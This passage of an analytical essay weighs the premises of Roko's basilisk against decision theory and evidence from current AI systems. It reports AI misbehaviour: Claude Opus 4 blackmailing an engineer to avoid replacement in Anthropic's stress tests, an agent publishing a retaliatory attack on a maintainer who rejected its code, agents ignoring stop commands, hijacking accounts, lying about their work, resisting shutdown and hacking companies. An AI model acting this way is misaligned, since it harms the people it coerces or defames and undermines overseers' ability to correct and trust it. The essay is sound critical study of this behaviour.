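- It can be reckless and prefer the final ticket.
- It can be timid and reject one of the trades, which means turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It can deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C must be better than A.

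Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless answer, which philosophers call fanaticism. He argues that people who reject it must either refuse very good trades like the devil's or give up the principle about A, B and C. Their judgements may also depend on distant events they cannot affect. Someone who ignores expected value when the odds are poor could find that the right donation today depends on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, because that changes how likely the world's total happiness is to end up above a given level. MacAskill feels that people should not chase tiny probabilities of enormous value, but accepts that any decision theory that avoids recommending this has some other very counterintuitive result.

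*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a different lesson from Beckstead and Thomas. It treats refusing the mugger as rational and recommends extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken, and complete certainty if he claims he can do infinite harm. The essay concedes that this doesn't eliminate all reckless gambles, since new evidence can raise the probability of a large effect. Extreme confidence is also hard to reconcile with Ord's point that human reasoning often contains hidden mistakes.

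Beckstead, Thomas and Wilkinson make it harder to dismiss a threat just because it is improbable. But their puzzles specify how likely each outcome is, and the devil's tickets never shorten anyone's life. Even a fanatic who accepts Wilkinson's whole case would comply with the basilisk only if she thought *p* was larger than *q*, and would be just as determined to refuse if she thought *q* was larger.

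### Is the basilisk a mugging at all?

People who worry about AI often object to the comparison with Pascal's mugger. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at around 10% and says that he is not making an argument like Pascal's wager. *Pascal’s mugging*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that a mugging needs very small probabilities as well as very high stakes. Yudkowsky has written that people who try to reduce such risks should not argue from tiny probabilities. He added that if the probability can be arbitrarily small, the argument no longer depends on what the world is like.

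The worried forum member said much the same about the basilisk. Nobody expects to meet a wizard from outside the universe, but many people expect someone to build a superintelligence, so the two probabilities are quite different.

This is a fair point about premise 1, but the argument has six other premises. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a credence of 90% and each of the others a credence of 10%, assuming that the premises before it are true. The chance that all seven are true is then 0.9 in a million. That is slightly too low to justify complying in the running example, even before she considers opposed agents separately. If she gives the other six 50% each, the chance is about 1.4%. Häggström's 10% cannot replace these credences because it concerns catastrophes of any kind.

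At 1.4%, the basilisk is no longer a mugging, so a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities would not help her dismiss it. But she would still need a reason to think that Roko's agent is more likely than an opposed one. Evidence that superintelligence is coming is not such a reason, because the opposed agent would be a superintelligence too. Suppose she puts *p* at 1% and *q* at 1.1%, so that complying would leave her 1,001 units worse off on average. If she then reads about new progress in AI and doubles both figures, complying would leave her 2,001 units worse off on average.

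## What do today's AI systems show?

Progress in AI doesn't show whether to fear Roko's agent or an opposed one, but the behaviour of present AI systems might be more informative. Some have threatened people, and one seems to have retaliated against a man who got in its way. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. A model that is connected to tools such as email and allowed to take many steps by itself is called an AI agent.

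### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4 access to invented emails implying that it would soon be replaced by a new AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. According to Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model often threatened to reveal the affair if it was replaced. Anthropic later tested 16 models in total and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own models. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes these as stress tests, in which models under enough pressure did harmful things to reach their goals or to keep running.

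Unlike someone who reads Roko's post, the engineer could read the threat, knew who had sent it, and had not yet decided. An agent that follows causal decision theory could have sent the same email, because the email might cause him to change his mind. The experiment therefore doesn't show which decision theory a model follows.

It also shows a threat rather than a punishment. Premise 4 is about what an agent does after the threat has failed. The equivalent would be the model exposing the engineer after he had replaced it and nothing could bring it back.

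### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to the project, and he rejected it. The agent then published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

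Willison (2026) says that the change responded to a request labelled "Good first issue" and offered a minor gain in speed. Shambaugh regarded closing it as routine (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). The agent answered with a link to its blog, where it accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

On 11 February the agent published a follow-up, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026). It planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", to consider appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers, and to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is named crabby-rathbun.

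These plans suggest the attack could still have achieved something. Shambaugh could have reopened the request, his colleagues could have overruled him, and other maintainers might have treated the agent's next contribution more kindly. Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. If so, the attack put pressure on a decision he could still change, which a punishment under premise 4 could not do.

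It is unclear how much of this the agent did by itself. Its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, and the operator switched between models from several companies. The operator claimed to have sent mostly short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have read the attack before the agent published it. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator also wrote that they "did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

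The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back when necessary and not let humans bully it, but also not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. But the agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared.

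Shambaugh considered three explanations:

- The agent wrote the attack without being told to (75%). It was active around the clock for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours into that stretch, according to The Shamblog. It also produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them.
- The operator ordered or approved the attack (20%). The operator is anonymous, might have invented the whole statement, and could have sent the agent messages at any time. Nobody else has seen records of what the agent did outside GitHub.
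- A human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat, and there was no agent (5%). One early study estimated that humans posing as bots were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

These estimates come only from the victim, but he also set out the evidence against his preferred explanation. The operator's later behaviour is hard to interpret. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator apologised but never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

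Even if the first explanation is right, the personality file may have led fairly directly to the attack. An agent that has read that it is a god and should not stand down doesn't need a grudge of its own to write an angry post about someone who turned it away.

The case bears slightly on premise 3. The agent identified a living man and researched him online fairly easily, but it made obvious factual errors about him. If it couldn't correctly describe a living programmer with a public record, it is far from able to reconstruct the mind of someone long dead.

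In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had pressured a real software maintainer during testing. The agent used fake personas to defend malicious code, according to the OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026).

### Counting incidents on X

Single cases cannot show how common such behaviour is. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to count cases from ordinary use. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what an AI system's users or developers want. They also counted related behaviour that was covert or conflicted with those wishes, but not both.

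The researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or shock. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a conversation with a chatbot. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9, where 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that an explanation related to scheming seemed more plausible than a mundane one. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, and these described 698 separate incidents.

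To check the scores, the researchers had two people and nine models rate 52 posts. The two people agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The scoring is therefore about as consistent as human judgement. But the human and model ratings were based on the same screenshots, so a convincing fake or a misleading caption could have made them all wrong.

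Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that models may have become more inclined to scheme, but that people may also have used more agents or become more interested in reporting incidents. Several new agentic models and OpenClaw came out during those months. If people ran five times as many agents in March as in October, each agent could have misbehaved as rarely as before. The actual rate of misbehavior is unknown because the study did not count the occasions on which agents behaved well.

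Most of the incidents were minor, and about three quarters scored 5. None scored 9, and only the attack on Shambaugh scored 8. One agent kept deleting a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. Another, which had lost access to a chat service, took over a second agent's account. After another model refused to transcribe a video, a coding agent falsely claimed that people with hearing impairments needed the transcript.

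In nearly all the examples the study lists, the agents worked around an obstacle or gave a false account of their work. The attack on Shambaugh is the only example of an agent retaliating against the person who had stopped it. If anything, this suggests that present agents seldom retaliate when they can find another way to finish the job. A believer could answer that people rarely notice subtle retaliation, or that future agents will have more reason to deter interference.

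### Lessons from talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warned that research on AI scheming was repeating the mistakes of the 1960s and 1970s, when several psychologists believed they were teaching apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. By 1978, many researchers expected that people would soon be able to talk to apes.

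The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped so too. He recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange over and over. The simplest explanation was that apes produced signs almost at random until someone gave them what they wanted. Earlier researchers had remembered successes like "water bird" without counting the failures.

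Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, found the same reliance on anecdotes in research on AI. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to him, claiming to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

They also found that many studies lacked a proper comparison or never stated a null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that an experiment should try to rule out. In one study, models gave wrong answers after researchers told them to, as one would expect from models that follow instructions. In another, researchers counted some unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although the model might just have played badly. That study also had stronger evidence, since one model tried to rewrite the board position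 in 74% of its games.

Frightening details can make a result seem more significant than it is. Some models kept working on mathematics problems after researchers told them to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. Nobody would see a model that wavered between the two desserts as a threat to humanity.

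Critics of the blackmail experiment point out that its designers removed other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result is therefore better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it, though these conditions don't make the threats unreal or show that a model would never make them elsewhere. Premise 4 requires an agent to be both able and inclined to punish people.

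Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose their method partly in response to such criticisms. They collected incidents from real use rather than from scenarios arranged by researchers. Their evidence still depends on what users found striking enough to post, much as the ape researchers relied on the signs they found striking. Without a control group, they often can't rule out the ordinary explanation that the agents misunderstood or forgot their instructions. They admit this about the most harmful incidents, including deleted databases.

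Summerfield and colleagues argue that people should judge the evidence for scheming without regard to how much is at stake, because otherwise they will tend to confirm what they already fear. They are replying to the objection that such a great danger justifies accepting weaker evidence. Expected value reasoning also requires judging probability separately from the stakes. The size of a punishment may affect what someone should do about a given probability, but it cannot raise that probability.

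### Did the models learn revenge from stories?

The scenario in which an AI learns that it will be replaced and discovers the engineer's secret resembles the plot of a thriller. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including novels about vengeful machines, accounts of real blackmail and quarrels between programmers. Summerfield and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that models can copy the malicious schemes they find in this writing. They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home.

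Researchers could test how much the stories matter by training two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text without stories about hostile AI, and putting both in the blackmail scenario. If only the first blackmailed the engineer, that would suggest it had learned the behaviour from the stories. If both did, the stories would be a less likely cause, although the second model could still have learned about blackmail from stories about people.

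Training can affect behaviour in ways nobody intended. A study of "emergent misalignment", which Summerfield and colleagues praise for carefully testing how far harmful behaviour spreads, found that extra training on one narrow task can make a model behave badly in many other situations. But the study does not show that a few stories in an enormous collection of text would have the same effect.

The blackmail experiment gives Roko's argument less support if the model was imitating a story. A model that copies a plot hasn't worked out that threats are effective, so its behaviour doesn't show that more intelligent systems will reach that conclusion. But imitation could itself lead to punishment, in a way that decision theory doesn't cover. A future system that had learned from Roko's post might act like the AI he described even if it gained nothing by doing so.

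Such a system would also have learned from the many people who rejected Roko's argument, and from stories about kind machines and machines that hate their makers. Nobody can tell from the existence of these texts which behavior it would imitate. It might also have stopped imitating anything by the time it became a superintelligence, because developers train models in other ways after the models have learned from text.

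### How language models play against their own kind

The case for premise 4 is stronger if the agent follows a logical decision theory, so it would help to know how current models reason when other agents can predict them or are similar to them. Philosophers call such cases Newcomb-like problems. One example is a prisoner's dilemma between copies of the same agent.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, using eleven levels from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

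Most of the models' choices changed with the similarity score. Six models always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated from some point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and its stated reason was often that its choice could not affect the other player's. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten games at 80% but in none at 100%. When models cooperated, their written reasoning was mostly that cooperating would earn them more, because a similar player would probably do the same. The common good seldom came up.

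Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning with a number *b*, the probability that if one player switched strategy, the other would too. A shared strategy is stable if neither player expects to gain by switching. When *b* is 0, this is the standard test in game theory, and both players defect. When *b* is 1, the players are effectively exact copies and should choose whatever is best for both. In the version of the game used here, full cooperation is the only stable outcome if *b* is above 1/2.

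Two language models are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, instructions and surrounding software. A person and a future superintelligence share none of these, so even an agent that reasoned as the six models did might treat *b* as close to zero when considering people alive today.

The models also often failed to distinguish meaningful similarity scores from meaningless ones. In one version, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two of the five models in this test treated the score as noise, and even those sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. In the first experiment, three models cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

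An agent that reasoned as badly as these models might punish readers of Roko's post whose fear had nothing to do with its real policy, although it would gain nothing. Premise 4 could therefore be true because of the agent's mistake.

More capable models may lean further away from causal decision theory. Kundu and colleagues quote a finding from Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more. They credit Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues with discovering the trend. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news would be if one learned one had chosen them. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is good news because a similar player has probably cooperated too.

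The scores behind that finding also have problems. A commenter under *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* pointed to a question in which an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will follow causal decision theory, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which was scored as favouring causal decision theory, although someone who disliked that theory might also see no duty to warn her. If the published figures include such questions, they probably understate how far the model favours the evidential theory. Models may also have picked up their preference from forum posts, in which case the trend would reflect what they had read.

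A superintelligence that followed evidential decision theory would not necessarily punish anyone. Suppose it already knows that a woman refused to help. Deciding to punish her would not be evidence that she had helped, so any downside of the punishment would count against it. For the same reason, a hitchhiker who followed this theory would not pay her driver after reaching the city. The theory might recommend punishment if the agent had to choose its policy before looking at any records, because a strict policy could then be evidence that people had foreseen it and helped. Logical decision theories can recommend punishment even after the agent knows that the woman refused. A trend towards the evidential theory therefore supports premise 4 much less than it first appears to.

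### Which premises gain support?

None of these observations supports premise 2, that the agent will care what people did before it existed. The engineer and Shambaugh both affected an AI system that was already running. Researchers could test a case closer to the basilisk by giving an agent records of someone who had opposed its development years earlier and had no further influence over it. If the agent gave up some of its resources to harm that person, without any instruction or hint, this would bear directly on premises 2 and 4.

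The evidence we have raises the probability of premise 4 only a little. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some earlier agents would threaten or attack people if a superintelligence is going to punish people for the past. If it isn't, the chance might still be 80%, since agents can do this to get their way, to follow a careless instruction or to imitate a story. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, which raises a credence of 1% to about 1.1%. These figures are guesses, but the ratio can be large only if such behaviour is unlikely without a tendency to punish people for the past, and it has too many other explanations to be unlikely.

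Evidence from today's systems slightly weakens premise 5. Kundu and colleagues predicted which kinds of similarity would influence the models, but found that the differences hardly mattered. Rathbun's operator claimed not to know why the agent had attacked Shambaugh. People can predict much of what present models do. For example, they can predict that most models will defect when they know nothing about the other player. But if researchers who can run a model as often as they like still misjudge it in a simple game, someone who has never seen a superintelligence is unlikely to know how it will treat her.

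In both cases, the AI acted against someone who had got in its own way, whether or not he was helping AI in general. Shambaugh had obstructed the agent that targeted him. A believer might take this as a small sign that AI systems punish people who stand in the way of AI, and so as evidence against an opposed agent (premise 7). But in Anthropic's test, the model threatened the engineer because he was about to replace it with a newer AI system. If future systems do the same, a person who gives money to speed up AI could be helping the rival of the system that later has the power to punish her.

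## How can each side be held to account?

Present AI systems give little evidence about whether a superintelligence would punish or reward people, so believers and sceptics will keep making claims that nobody can check for a long time, if ever. Other people can still ask whether each side has supported its claims and whether it would notice if they were wrong.

Suppose three people are arguing about an old bridge. One says it will collapse this winter, another says it won't, and the third says drivers should take the valley road instead. Each of the first two needs evidence for their claim about the bridge's strength. The third can manage with less, because even a modest chance of collapse may justify a short detour. But she also has to show that the valley road is safer, because if it floods every winter, her advice is bad even if the bridge is weak.

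People who argue about superintelligence bear the burden of proof for their own claims, whether they say that it will punish or reward people, that it won't, or that the prospect is a reason to act. A sceptic who says only that a believer hasn't made his case just has to point to the gap in it. If she says that no superintelligence will ever punish anyone for the past, she is making a prediction and has to support it. A believer who asks for a donation has to show that giving is safer than not giving, which is harder than showing that some agent might punish people.

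Some people place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others, and some place it on whoever exposes others to danger. These rules conflict in the wider debate on AI, because restrictions limit what companies may do and the companies' work may endanger everyone. A believer in the basilisk bears the burden under both rules, because he wants people to change how they use their money, and their donations to AI development will add to the danger if AI is dangerous.

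### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence trained with anything like today's methods would have goals very different from ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The book isn't about punishment, but its argument also concerns an agent that nobody has observed. Critics have asked what could count as evidence against that argument.

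In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares calls the death of everyone on Earth the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence. He adds that a weaker view, that rushing to build one carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers. In an interview for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he compared his book's title to a warning that everyone on a bus will die if it goes over a cliff. He granted that a tree might catch the bus, but said he would stop it before discussing the exact odds. The comparison is a good argument for stopping, which a 10% risk would be enough to justify. But it doesn't show that extinction is the most likely outcome.

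In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the book for lacking evidence. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work with AI, so they could lose a lot of money if governments followed the book's advice. This is a reason to check their claims carefully, but their argument should be judged on its merits.

The critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book want a theory about future systems to make testable predictions about earlier ones too, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an actual superintelligence. They compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. She might, but many other motives could lead her to share food, and the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence.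 They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables instead of setting out their premises clearly.

The complaint about premises is weaker if we look beyond the book. A month before the book came out, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, summarised MIRI's case in five points. The points are that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, that building it would then be lethally dangerous, and that governments can prevent this if they act forcefully enough. A critic can reject any of the five and explain why.

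A commenter under the Mechanize essay defended arguments that don't rely on experiments. He thought it silly to dismiss a danger implied by how something is built just because nobody has seen it yet. Some behaviour may also appear only in very capable systems. For example, an AI that can't work out how to deceive its trainers won't try, however dangerous its goals are. Soares similarly thinks present systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity.

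Structural arguments are legitimate, but people can still test them without an experiment by looking for a step that doesn't hold. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the training of AI to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could change only our genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network and so controls the result more closely. The commenter answers that developers make these adjustments with one fairly simple rule, so their control is cruder than it sounds. This exchange didn't require a superintelligence, and it made the analogy seem less certain than either side had suggested.

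### Who can claim the evidence?

The book's online appendix lists six kinds of behaviour as signs of "alien drives":

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in tests and wrote computer worms.
- Several models chose to let a human die in a hypothetical scenario so that they could keep running.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
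- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicts exactly this, and that it contradicts the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are human failings and are rare, so they fit a theory of "human drives" better.

Each side has compared its own theory with a convenient rival. The six cases count against the view that it is easy to make AIs nice, but that helps every other theory too. The "human drives" theory will be hard to refute if any bad behaviour that some human has also shown counts in its favour. The appendix contains a better candidate for a test. Models act very strangely when people give them prompts designed to confuse them or get round their safety training. Barnett and colleagues accept that this behaviour is alien but doubt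 that it reveals much about a superintelligence, since nobody may be trying to trick it in this way. To settle the dispute, both sides would have to name in advance some behaviour, under ordinary conditions, that only one theory predicts.

Even that might not settle how dangerous AI is. Another commenter pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could also be disastrous, because she would have preferences other people don't share.

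*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book's publication. It describes how AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and to hack other companies in July, and how large groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. These incidents are much more serious than a chatbot flattering people. They give anyone who thought that AI systems would stay within their instructions unless a person misused them good reason to change their mind.

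How strongly the incidents support the book depends on what it led people to expect and on how well other theories explain them. If AIs cheat because training rewards it but have no alien goals, incidents like these might be almost as likely as they would be if the book were right. They would then support the book only slightly.

Whenever an observation supports a theory, its absence must count against the theory to some extent. A defender of the book may say that dangerous behaviour will appear only in far more capable systems, so the good behaviour of present ones is no evidence against the book. She then can't count their bad behaviour as evidence for it, unless she explains why her theory predicts some trouble at this stage. Barnett and colleagues treat the millions of harmless conversations people have with AI every day as evidence against the book, so they should likewise accept a wave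 of harmful incidents as at least some evidence for it.

Some critics judge the book by where it came from. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* says it is hard to forget that the book comes from the same community as Roko's basilisk. Most of that community rejected the basilisk, but even if everyone in it had believed it, a bad argument about punishment wouldn't show that a different argument about extinction was wrong.

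### What sceptics have to show

Sceptics often make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, where they seldom have to spell it out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to correct this by writing popular sceptical arguments as numbered premises. One of these, the Distraction Argument, has two:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate debates on policy, helps companies turn attention to the future, and leads politicians to focus on future AI in their proposals for laws.
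2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI is doing today.

Writing the argument out like this makes it easier to check. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and may also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. Extra money could also pay for work on both present harms and future risks. Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and campaigners have also signed warnings about extinction.

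Even a sound version of this argument would show only that the warnings do some harm, which they could do whether or not they are true. Anyone who claims that AI won't cause a catastrophe needs a separate argument.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, separate sceptics, who accept that AI poses some risk but doubt its extent, from denialists, who dismiss it altogether. They rightly object to people who say that we don't understand intelligence and therefore needn't worry, since ignorance about a danger isn't evidence of safety. But they sort sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that every argument contains a mistake. To one sceptic's argument that many things would have to go wrong before AI could threaten humanity's existence, they reply that AI is already harmful, which may be true but doesn't make the later steps any more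 likely.

Claiming that something is impossible requires as much justification as claiming that it is certain. According to Exame, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, sees "zero chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. No evidence could change the mind of a person who really had a credence of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

Sceptics also have records that others can examine. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander complains that since about 2019 the psychologist Steven Pinker has seemed, with each new model, to find it implausible that AI would become any more intelligent. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate and is hardly a neutral judge. If Alexander is right, Pinker should explain why his next forecast about progress deserves more trust. But his record wouldn't show that he is wrong about AI's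 dangers. He also argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. His critics should answer that argument whatever he expected of earlier models.

### Stating premises and making predictions

Numbered premises are useful because people often leave premises unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. In 76% of cases, the argument relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers were most likely to leave out values and definitions, perhaps because they thought them obvious.

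The study also compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk, who rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe current technology similarly. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The speed of improvement will become clear with time. Whether people could recover is harder to establish, because no one would be left to report an unrecoverable failure. The language models had to infer unstated premises, so speakers would do better to write down their own and give a credence for each.

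Supporters of a theory whose premises concern the distant future can still make precursor predictions, which are predictions the theory implies about present or near-future systems. These are informative only if rival theories don't imply them too. Some people have credited Yudkowsky with predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in the goals their designers gave them. A commenter under the Mechanize essay objected that researchers had seen this happen before Yudkowsky wrote about safe AI. In a 1998 paper, two of them reported that a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles after they rewarded it for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away. Anyone who knew of such cases could have expected more of them without a theory of alien goals.

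*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, makes precursor predictions with dates and figures. It describes how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* extracts 53 predictions from the scenario and points out that people can dismiss a vague worry more easily than a dated claim. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares also contains a story about a future AI, but as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes, they offer it only as an example of how a disaster might happen. They therefore can't be faulted for details that turn out wrong or claim credit for any that come true.

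The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had gone 58–66% as fast as in the scenario. At 65%, an event predicted for a year after publication would take about a year and a half. The mean across individual predictions was higher, at 75%, but the forecasters considered it a worse measure and led with the lower result. They also linked to a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its result, so readers can calculate the pace differently.

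But in the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI agents had improved at programming faster than the forecasters had expected. In November, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, discussed a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He cited an estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as was forecast in the scenario for March 2027.

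These results are evidence about the speed of AI progress. A scenario can correctly predict when AI learns to program and still be wrong about whether it then seizes power. In the basilisk argument, the results are relevant only to premise 1, that someone will build a superintelligent agent.

A prediction must also be precise enough to be proved wrong. Otherwise, the forecaster can later choose whichever meaning makes her right. Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and has described this as a country of geniuses in a data centre, but it isn't obvious how anyone would know when this had arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* therefore gave the forecast a definite meaning before arguing that it was unlikely to come true.

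### Saying what would change one's mind

People can also say beforehand what evidence would make them revise a belief. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people who fear an AI catastrophe should seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in June 2025. He suspected that they would otherwise keep saying that superhuman AI was about to arrive. He compared his proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a certain level. But a stop-loss order specifies a price, whereas Valentine admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today", so both sides could claim in 2028 that the condition supported their view.

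*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this better. It grades an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human, by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

A public change of mind is easier to judge when the reasons are on record. According to FutureSearch, a company that contributed to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, three of the other forecasters moved their dates back during 2025, and by January 2026 Jurkovic had a median of late 2029 for AGI. By November he thought that superintelligence might well arrive by early 2028 unless somebody slowed it down. He had moved in both directions as evidence came in, as one would expect of someone paying attention to it. The blogger thezvi,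 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, when AI companies had already described how fast they were moving. If those people had announced beforehand what would change their minds, others could have told whether they were late.

### Bets, scores and exchanges

A bet makes it costly to claim more confidence than one has. But a bet on the end of the world is hard to arrange, because the person who predicts it can't collect. Two commenters on the Mechanize essay tried to solve this by having the sceptic, who put the chance of human extinction this century well below 1%, pay $1,000 immediately. If the world carried on as usual, the other would return $2,000 at the end of 2034, increased in line with the world's stock markets.

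If the borrower invests the $1,000 in the same shares and the world survives, she will have $1,000 in today's money and owe $2,000. She should therefore expect to gain only if she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that she won't have to repay or that money will no longer matter. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance should decline. The terms also depended heavily on trust. The sceptic at first wanted three times his stake back. He guessed there was a 25% chance of not being repaid for reasons unrelated to AI, far higher than the chance he gave to extinction.

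People can back a prediction with how they live as well as with money. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. This suggests that he believes his prediction, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

People who would rather not gamble can have their forecasts scored. One common rule counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between this number and the forecast. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters can't improve their average score by exaggerating their confidence.

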